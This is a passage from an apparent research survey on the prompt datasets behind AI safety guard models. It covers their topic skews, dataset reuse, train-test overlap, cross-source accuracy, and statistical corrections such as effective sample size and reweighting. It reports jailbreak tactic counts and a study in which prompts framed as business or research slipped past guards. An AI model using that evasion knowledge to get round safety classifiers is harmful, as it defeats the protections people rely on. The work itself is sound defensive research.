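The log may still contain prompts in the categories that show zero. A category that made up 2% of the pool would have about 400 prompts, but a random draw of 60 would miss it about 30% of the time. Li and colleagues found log prompts about privacy and code interpreter abuse when they needed to fill gaps. The filter also matters, because none of the seven categories with no additional prompts matches any of the five labels OpenAI's classifier used. The comparison is therefore only weak evidence that users seldom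 ask about fraud or copyright, though it is a good guide to what dominates the flagged part of this log.

Yu and colleagues faced the same lack of data when they tried to estimate the risk of copyright violations. They could find no reliable figure for the share of WildChat's jailbreak prompts that concern copyright, so they used the share of all messages that contain a well-known jailbreak text. Tactics and subjects in the logs have each been counted, but little is known about which tactics are used for which subjects.

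How evenly a benchmark covers topics also depends on the category scheme. SORRY-Bench's 440 prompts are split evenly across 44 topics, but the relabelling with Llama Guard 3's 14 categories was uneven. Llama Guard 3 classified 353 of the prompts as unsafe. An even split would have put about 25 of these in each category, but four categories had fewer than ten.

The study is less useful for comparing wording, because Xie and colleagues deliberately phrased every prompt in the basic version of SORRY-Bench as a command. They then made 20 other versions, including questions, slang and misspellings, so that testers could study the effect of phrasing separately. They note that all the prompts in AdvBench, a model-generated set, are commands too. This is a direct measurement of uniform wording, but only of grammatical form, and commands can differ in many other ways.

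### Whether one collection can predict another

Zhao and colleagues compared datasets differently in their paper introducing WildChat. They trained a separate copy of the language model Llama-2 7B on the opening prompts from each of several datasets, then measured how well each copy predicted prompts from the other datasets. The score was the average negative log-likelihood, which is lower when a model gives the actual text a higher probability. A model that gave each token a probability of 0.5 would score 0.69, and at 0.25 it would score 1.39. If one dataset covers the kinds of text in another, a model trained on the first should score low on the second.

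Training a model on one collection and testing it on another can reveal a one-sided relationship, which a similarity score can't. A model trained on a broad collection may perform well on a narrow one, while a model trained on the narrow collection performs badly on the broad one.

The model trained on WildChat predicted prompts from Open Assistant, which volunteers wrote, and ShareGPT better than every model except the one trained on the dataset being predicted. It also came close to the best scores on Alpaca, which a language model wrote, and Dolly, which experts wrote. In a map of 10,000 opening prompts from each dataset, WildChat's prompts covered nearly the same areas as the others', plus some additional ones.

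The map used samples of equal size, but it is only a visual check. The prediction test trained on 70% of each dataset, which is about 10,500 prompts for Dolly and many times more for WildChat. A model usually improves with more examples, so some of WildChat's advantage may come from its size. Training on samples of equal size would show how much.

Most of these prompts were also harmless. OpenAI's classifier flagged 0.01% of the prompts in Alpaca and none in Dolly, compared with about 6% in WildChat. The test therefore supports the claim that WildChat covers ordinary requests broadly, but it could have given the same result even if WildChat's harmful requests were all nearly identical.

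Results from the researchers' other classifier, Detoxify, give a hint of what the harmful part of each dataset contains. Insults were the most common of its six labels in Alpaca, Dolly, Open Assistant and ShareGPT. The only exception was WildChat, where other labels were more common than insults and sexually explicit content was the most common. However, the rates in the other four datasets are very low, and the threshold is so low that many of the insults may be false alarms.

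### Severity, and the sources side by side

None of these comparisons rated severity. The closest study that did is *SciHazard* (2026), which rated several test sets of dangerous scientific requests on the same five-level scale. It placed 76% of the questions in one set, SafeScientist, at the highest level, and describes these as catastrophic but mostly infeasible scenarios. Questions in two other sets, SOSBench and SafeSci, were mostly at lower levels. Even within one field, then, a test set's severity depends heavily on its makers' choices. The study didn't include a chat log, so it can't show whether real users' requests are milder.

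Child sexual exploitation was one of the three largest categories in Li and colleagues' pool of LMSYS-Chat-1M prompts, which is evidence against calling log prompts mild as a group. Some of those prompts will be false alarms, but a collection can contain both a lot of harmless erotica and many very serious requests.

The table below combines these comparisons with the separate evidence on each source. "Measured" means researchers counted the property in at least one collection. "Inferred" means the conclusion rests on individual examples or on how people produce the prompts. Only the tactic counts come from the same method for different sources, and even for those counts, the log prompts had been filtered.

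| Source | Topic | Wording | Severity | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-derived | Measured: sexual requests are the largest group in both public logs, under a classifier with no fraud or privacy label | Measured: 5.5 to 6.9 jailbreak tactics per prompt, after filtering | Inferred: much harmless fiction, but also many requests involving children | Measured: 37% of the hostile or coercive turns found in LMSYS-Chat-1M exactly repeat an earlier one |
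| Crowd-written | Measured: crime, drugs and other malicious acts make up 45% of Anthropic's attacks but 7% of STAR's | Measured: 1.8 jailbreak tactics per prompt in HH-RLHF | Inferred: anything from harmless questions to violent crime | Inferred: some workers reused templates, but nobody has counted the copies |
| Model-generated | Inferred: close to the researcher's list of categories, unless training rewards only success | Measured: every AdvBench prompt is a command. Inferred: most prompts state the harmful purpose openly | Inferred: close to the levels that the researcher asks for | Measured: removing near-duplicates cut one GPT-4 test set by about a third |

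## What the skews do to guard models and tests, and what mixing can repair

Guard models usually do best on prompts from the source that supplied their training data. In one comparison with a single guard design, they lost 6 to 15 points when the test prompts came from another source. Adding a small number of chat-log prompts to a training set can recover much of the loss on tests drawn from chat logs. But a mixture of many datasets can be less varied than it looks, because several popular ones took their prompts from the same crowdworkers.

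### How prompts pass from one dataset to another

Anthropic published two crowd-written collections, the red-team dataset and the Helpful and Harmless dataset. Other developers have reused both, and later papers don't always distinguish between them. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, built the training data for Meta's first guard model from the opening messages in one of the collections. They describe that collection as preference data about harmlessness, which fits Helpful and Harmless, but they cite the paper on the red-team dataset.

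The crowdworkers' choice of subjects carried over into Llama Guard's training data. Meta's in-house red team labelled the 13,997 prompts in the final set and judged 6,769 of them unsafe. Of those, 58% fell under criminal planning, 26% under violence and hate, 4% under sexual content and 1% under self-harm. The effective number of categories is 3.2 out of 6. Criminal planning's share is inflated because the category also includes crimes that fit no other category. Even so, the training data contained few of the sexual requests that dominate the public chat logs.

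Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2024), in *AEGIS*, took their prompts from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, not from its red-team dataset. They had a language model write new answers and paid 12 annotators to label the results. Criminal planning is again the largest harm category, with 24% of the harm labels, and self-harm has 1.5%. The labels cover whole conversations, so the new answers also influenced these shares. Two of the three guard models they trained on this data were versions of Llama Guard, which had already been trained on Anthropic's crowd-written prompts.

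*Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) built a dataset of safe answers from 2,000 random questions in the red-team dataset. GPT-3.5 turned the questions into commands, so the subjects are the crowdworkers' but the wording is partly a model's. The paper also used the red-team dataset to train the program that scored the answers for harmfulness, and took one of its safety tests from Helpful and Harmless. Bianchi and colleagues argue that this reuse should not affect the results because the tests come from a different distribution, but that is less convincing for the Helpful and Harmless test, which Anthropic's crowdworkers also wrote.

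*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) started from more than 28,000 opening questions, taken from the red-team dataset and one other source. The larger release has 333,963 labelled question-answer pairs but only 16,851 different prompts, because each prompt has about six answers and more than three people labelled each answer on average. The dataset's size is therefore a poor measure of how many different requests it contains.

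WildGuard's training set includes prompts from all of these routes except Llama Guard and BeaverTails. According to Rao and colleagues' breakdown, all 2,130 of its harmful annotator-written prompts come from Anthropic's two collections. Aegis supplied 1,997 of them, and the other 133 came either through Safety-Tuned LLaMAs or directly from Helpful and Harmless. Someone who read only the list of sources might think several independent groups wrote these prompts.

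The reuse continues in newer guard models. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes a small guard model trained on WildGuard's training set, with new category labels from GPT-4.1. For *Granite Guardian* (2024), IBM had people label opening prompts from Helpful and Harmless, then used an early version of its guard model to pick more prompts that were hard to label. That selection favours ambiguous prompts, but it can't add subjects that the crowdworkers never wrote about. *ExpGuard* (2026), which describes a guard model for specialised fields, uses embeddings to compare its data with older datasets. It reports an overlap of 18.6% with BeaverTails, which it attributes to both datasets drawing on Helpful and Harmless, and 5.1% with WildGuard's data.

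Reuse also weakens tests, because a guard may have been trained on the test prompts. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) removed overlapping prompts from its training data, then checked the final set of 464,092 items for remaining overlap. Of the 1,964 test prompts in Aegis 2.0, a later version of Aegis, 21.3% still overlapped with the training data, and 176 were word-for-word matches. The overlap was only 3.2% for ToxicChat, whose prompts come from a chat log. Part of the difference probably comes from shared sources, since Aegis 2.0 also draws on Helpful and Harmless, according to *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026). The check could not detect translated copies, so the true overlap may be higher.

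### Training on one source and testing on another

*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) gives the clearest evidence that the source of prompts matters. It trained the same guard design, built on the same Llama model, on three datasets separately and tested each version on all three. The scores are F1 (maximum 100), which penalises both missed harmful prompts and false alarms.

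| Training data | Test: Aegis 2.0 | Test: WildGuard | Test: ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | 88.0 | 82.9 | 70.4 |
| WildGuard | 82.3 | 88.9 | 69.3 |
| ToxicChat | 79.4 | 73.8 | 83.7 |

Each version did best on the test from its own dataset. The versions trained on Aegis 2.0 and WildGuard lost about 6 points on each other's tests, but both were at least 13 points behind on ToxicChat. Training on other data therefore seems to prepare a model least well for prompts from a chat log. Crowd-written prompts shared by Aegis 2.0 and WildGuard may have helped those two versions on each other's tests.

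Differences in labelling could explain some of these losses. ToxicChat's annotators judged whether a message was toxic, while Aegis 2.0 follows a longer list of safety risks. A guard can interpret a message correctly and still lose points for applying the wrong policy. The datasets also differ in size, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of who wrote the prompts.

An experiment by Rao and colleagues avoids most of these problems because it changes only one part of the training data. They retrained WildGuard without its 1,888 log prompts, half of them harmful, which made up about 2% of the training items. The F1 score on ToxicChat fell by 10.3 points, from 70.8 to about 60.5. The average over five public tests fell by only 2.2 points, nearly all of it due to ToxicChat. On WildGuard's own test set, which consists of model-generated prompts, the score fell by just 0.2, so a developer who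 relied on that test would have seen almost no benefit from the log prompts.

The other sources also helped. Removing the model-generated jailbreaks from the training data lowered the score on jailbreaks in WildGuard's test set by 8.4 points. Removing the annotator-written prompts lowered the overall score on that test set by 2.1 points, although it contains no such prompts. Training on annotator-written prompts can evidently help a guard classify model-generated ones.

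They may also help with chat logs. Llama Guard scored 58 on ToxicChat before Ghosh and colleagues trained it further on Aegis. Afterwards, the version trained to treat borderline cases as unsafe scored 64, and the version trained to treat them as safe scored 68. On a measure that doesn't depend on the guard's cutoff between safe and unsafe, the gain was smaller, from 0.66 to about 0.70. The new versions also used a different written policy, so the extra prompts may not explain the whole gain.

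### A fall from 91% to 34%

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 he created for the study. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones.

These two figures are not directly comparable, because the sets contain different proportions of harmless prompts. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones, so a guard that never flagged anything would score about 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one. Young also gives each model's accuracy on all harmful prompts, which makes a fairer comparison possible. The last two columns below are calculated from the published totals, and they are ranges because Young doesn't say how many of the ten harmless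 new prompts each model got right.

| Guard model | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Harmful public prompts caught | Harmful new prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
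| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

The three models that did best on the public prompts really did get worse at catching harmful prompts in the new set, where the share each caught was at least 30 percentage points lower. But LlamaGuard-3-8B caught about the same share of harmful prompts in both sets, so its reported fall of 26 points comes almost entirely from the sets' different proportions of harmless prompts.

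One possible explanation is that the public prompts overlap with the training data, which Young suspects but says he can't prove. Another is that Qwen3Guard learned to recognize a particular style of prompt. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), its 1.19 million training samples include prompts that language models generated from a few seed prompts for each policy category. Many of these may state their purpose openly, as prompts in other model-generated collections do. The new prompts mostly present a request as business or research, and the five guards' errors could come from having few prompts framed that way in their training data.

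The new prompts may also be harder. Young wrote them to get past guards, so they would probably be difficult for a guard trained on any data. Some of the labels are debatable. One published example is a question about which security measures protect against social engineering, which many policies would allow. Annotators agreed closely on the labels, but a guard that follows a different policy can still be marked wrong. A better test of overfitting would pair each public prompt with a new one of the same subject, style and difficulty.

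### When synthetic data works better

Model-generated training data can transfer well if it resembles what the guard will see in use. In *Backprompting*, Cheng, Gentile and colleagues (2025) trained a detector for health advice in chatbot answers. Their academic data came from research papers and online health communities, which don't read like a chatbot, so they had a language model write a question that each passage might answer and then answer that question. People labelled a few of the new answers, and a program extended those labels to similar answers.

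They tested four versions of the detector on a benchmark and on 5,000 real chatbot outputs from IBM, where they work. The last two columns are calculated from the error rates they report.

| Training data | Accuracy, benchmark | Accuracy, real outputs | False alarms, real outputs | Advice missed, of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | 81.3% | 96.1% | 194 | 1 |
| Synthetic | 82.1% | 97.5% | 123 | 0 |
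| Academic and synthetic, one stage | 75.6% | 99.2% | 35 | 3 |
| The same, then more synthetic | 85.3% | 97.1% | 143 | 0 |

Synthetic data alone produced about a third fewer false alarms than academic data, which is good evidence that imitating the right kind of text helps. But only 8 of the 5,000 real outputs contained health advice, too few to tell which version finds it best. A detector that never flagged anything would have been 99.8% accurate. The version with the highest accuracy on real outputs missed about three of the eight and came last on the benchmark, where 60% of the examples were advice.

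The ranking therefore depends on how common health advice is in the test. The test also uses chatbot answers rather than harmful prompts, so it supports only the general point that training data should resemble the text a guard model will classify.

In *Fence*, a JPMorgan study, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) wanted guards for two of the bank's applications, a search engine for financial reports and a chatbot that answers common questions about cash management, but had few examples of unsafe user messages. They gave a language model harmless messages from each application's users and a description of what to block, and it wrote unsafe messages in a similar style. A second model tried to tell real messages from synthetic ones and gave reasons for its labels. A third used those reasons to improve the instructions for the next round.

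They tested the guards only on real messages that people had labelled. For prompt injections, the average of the F1 scores for safe and unsafe messages was 0.92 with this method and 0.86 with data generated in a single pass. For off-topic messages, the scores were 0.66 and 0.45. A guard that labelled every message on-topic would have scored about 0.44, so training on single-pass data barely helped with that task.

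The difference may come from how the training sets were built. All the safe examples were real and all the unsafe ones were synthetic, so a guard could do well in training by recognising synthetic writing. The second model's feedback made that harder. The tests were small, with 114 unsafe messages for one task and 46 for the other. Both applications had narrow purposes, so the method may work less well for a general chatbot.

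Synthetic prompts aren't always easier for guard models to flag than human-written ones. In *NodeSyn* (2026), one guard model labelled as safe 13.7% of human-written prompts about self-harm, but 56.4% of those generated by a new method. Either the generated prompts were subtler or more of them were harmless. In both cases, a guard's score on one model-generated set would be a poor guide to its score on another.

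### What near-duplicates cost a test

A test with many similar prompts measures a guard less precisely than its size suggests. If a guard catches one request, it will probably catch a reworded copy, so the copy adds little information. Statisticians describe this with a correlation r between the guard's results on two prompts from the same family of similar prompts, which is 0 if the results are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same.

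Suppose a test has n prompts in families of m. Each prompt has m − 1 relatives, and the correlation with them multiplies the variance of the average score by 1 + (m − 1)r. The test is then about as precise as one with

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

unrelated prompts. Kaur applies this correction to safety benchmarks and gives the example of families of 25 with a correlation of 0.1. The divisor is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4, so the effective size is 29% of n.

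A test with 1,000 such prompts has an effective size of about 294. If a guard catches 80% of them, the margin of error is about 4.6 percentage points, rather than the 2.5 calculated from the full count. Adding more rewordings to the test's 40 families helps very little, because even with unlimited prompts in each family, the effective size could never exceed 40 / 0.1 = 400. Doubling the number of families would double the effective size.

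The correction also applies to Young's 145 new prompts. He gives a margin of error of 8.2 points, calculated as if the prompts were unrelated, but they belong to nine categories and many share a framing. With about 16 prompts per category and a correlation of 0.1 between prompts in the same category, the margin would grow to roughly 13 points. Qwen3Guard's fall is still much larger than that, so similarity among the prompts can't explain it.

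Test makers seldom report the correlation, which depends on the guard as well as the prompts. A guard that relies on keywords may treat every rewording alike, while small changes may alter another guard's verdicts. The formula also assumes families of similar size, and a few very large families reduce the effective size further. This especially affects tests drawn from chat logs, where a single jailbreak text can appear thousands of times.

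Removing near-duplicates before testing makes the result easier to interpret, but it changes what the test measures. If real users often paste the same text, a guard's performance on that text matters more than on a rare prompt. To reflect this, a tester can keep one copy and give it more weight.

### Reweighting and its limits

Weights can also correct a test's mix of subjects. If a category makes up a share s of the test and a share t of the target population, each prompt in that category gets the weight t/s. For example, prompts in a category that is twice as common in the test as in the target get a weight of 0.5. The weighted score estimates how a guard would do on the target mix.

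Suppose a test has 1,000 prompts from chat logs, of which 620 are sexual, 370 involve harassment and 10 involve self-harm. If a tester wants each category to make up a third of the score, the prompts need weights of 0.54, 0.90 and 33.3 respectively. Each self-harm prompt then counts as much as 62 sexual ones, and missing one more of the ten lowers a guard's score by 3.3 percentage points.

The effective size, the usual estimate of how much information is left, is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. The weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to about 11,590, so the effective size is 1,000,000 / 11,590, or about 86. The ten self-harm prompts account for 96% of the sum of squares, so they cause nearly all the loss.

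The same calculation shows which new prompts would help most. Adding 40 self-harm prompts would raise the effective size from 86 to 370. Doubling the other two categories would take 990 new prompts and raise the effective size only to 88. A tester who can add only a limited number of prompts should therefore add them to the rarest category.

Weights can't correct a skew within a category. If the ten self-harm prompts are ten versions of the same question, their large weight makes that question a third of the score. In training, a large weight could lead a guard to memorise the ten prompts instead of learning to recognise self-harm. Weighting also requires target shares. Nobody outside the companies that run major chatbots knows how harmful requests to them divide by type, so testers can only weight towards an assumed mix or a policy choice such as equal thirds.

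Weighting cannot restore a category that is missing from the test. Its share of the test is zero, so t/s is undefined and there are no prompts to weight. Kaur makes the more general point that, without an assumption linking test prompts to real ones, a perfect score puts no upper limit on how often a model fails in use. For example, a guard could miss every fraud request and still score perfectly on a test made from log prompts flagged under OpenAI's five older labels, if none of those prompts concerned fraud.

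### Caps, quotas and mixtures

Dataset makers more often change the mix itself, for example by capping how much any one dataset contributes. The training data for *GSPR* (2025), a guard model, include up to 3,000 safe and 3,000 unsafe items from most sources. This keeps BeaverTails, with more than 330,000 items, from swamping the smaller datasets. However, Aegis gets an allowance of the same size, and both datasets derive largely from prompts by Anthropic's crowdworkers. Capping each original source would prevent this double allowance, but the developer would have to trace where every prompt came from. A cap on datasets also does not change the proportions within each one.

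Quotas by category correct those proportions. Rao and colleagues listed narrow topics under 13 kinds of harm and had GPT-4 write prompts for each topic. The prompts are spread fairly evenly, with an effective number of 11.9 categories out of 13 when the "other harms" group is left out, though stereotypes and discrimination still have four times as many prompts as cyberattacks. Llama Guard's training data, which had no quotas, reached only 3.2 out of 6. But quotas apply only to subjects, so the prompts can still share wording typical of the model that wrote them. The list of categories can also omit a kind of harm.

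Using more generators is one way to vary the wording. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) had 74 open models write pairs of risky and harmless examples for each type of risk. This should dilute the quirks of any single model, but it adds much less variety than 74 independent writers would, because different models often give similar answers to the same instruction.

Mixing in another kind of source can do more, as log prompts did for WildGuard. The share of log prompts varies widely between datasets. In the training set of *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026), 384 of the 200,314 items, or 0.2%, are listed as toxic chats from LMSYS. The share of log prompts in WildGuard's data was about ten times as large. We can't tell whether 384 is enough without an experiment that removes them. Adding more log prompts would improve the wording, but it would also make sexual requests more common, because the logs are skewed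 towards them.

A mixture can create a new skew if one source or style is mostly harmful and another mostly harmless. *AprielGuard* (2025) describes its training data as balanced, and 40% of the 327,714 items are unsafe, but the share is 77% among items written as attacks and 25% among the rest. A guard could learn to treat the style of a jailbreak as a sign of harm and flag a harmless request that uses role-play. Rao and colleagues avoided this problem for jailbreaks by generating almost exactly as many harmless ones as harmful ones. They also took equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts from the logs.

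Later filtering can remove the variety that a mixture added. *CHASE* (2026) found that many of the unsafe prompts in BeaverTails were statements or opinions, not requests, and kept only the questions and instructions, about 14,000 prompts. This suited its goal of training a model against requests for harmful help. A guard trained only on the remaining prompts would have no examples of a user simply stating a hateful opinion. A quota by category would not reveal this gap, because the remaining questions could still cover hate speech.
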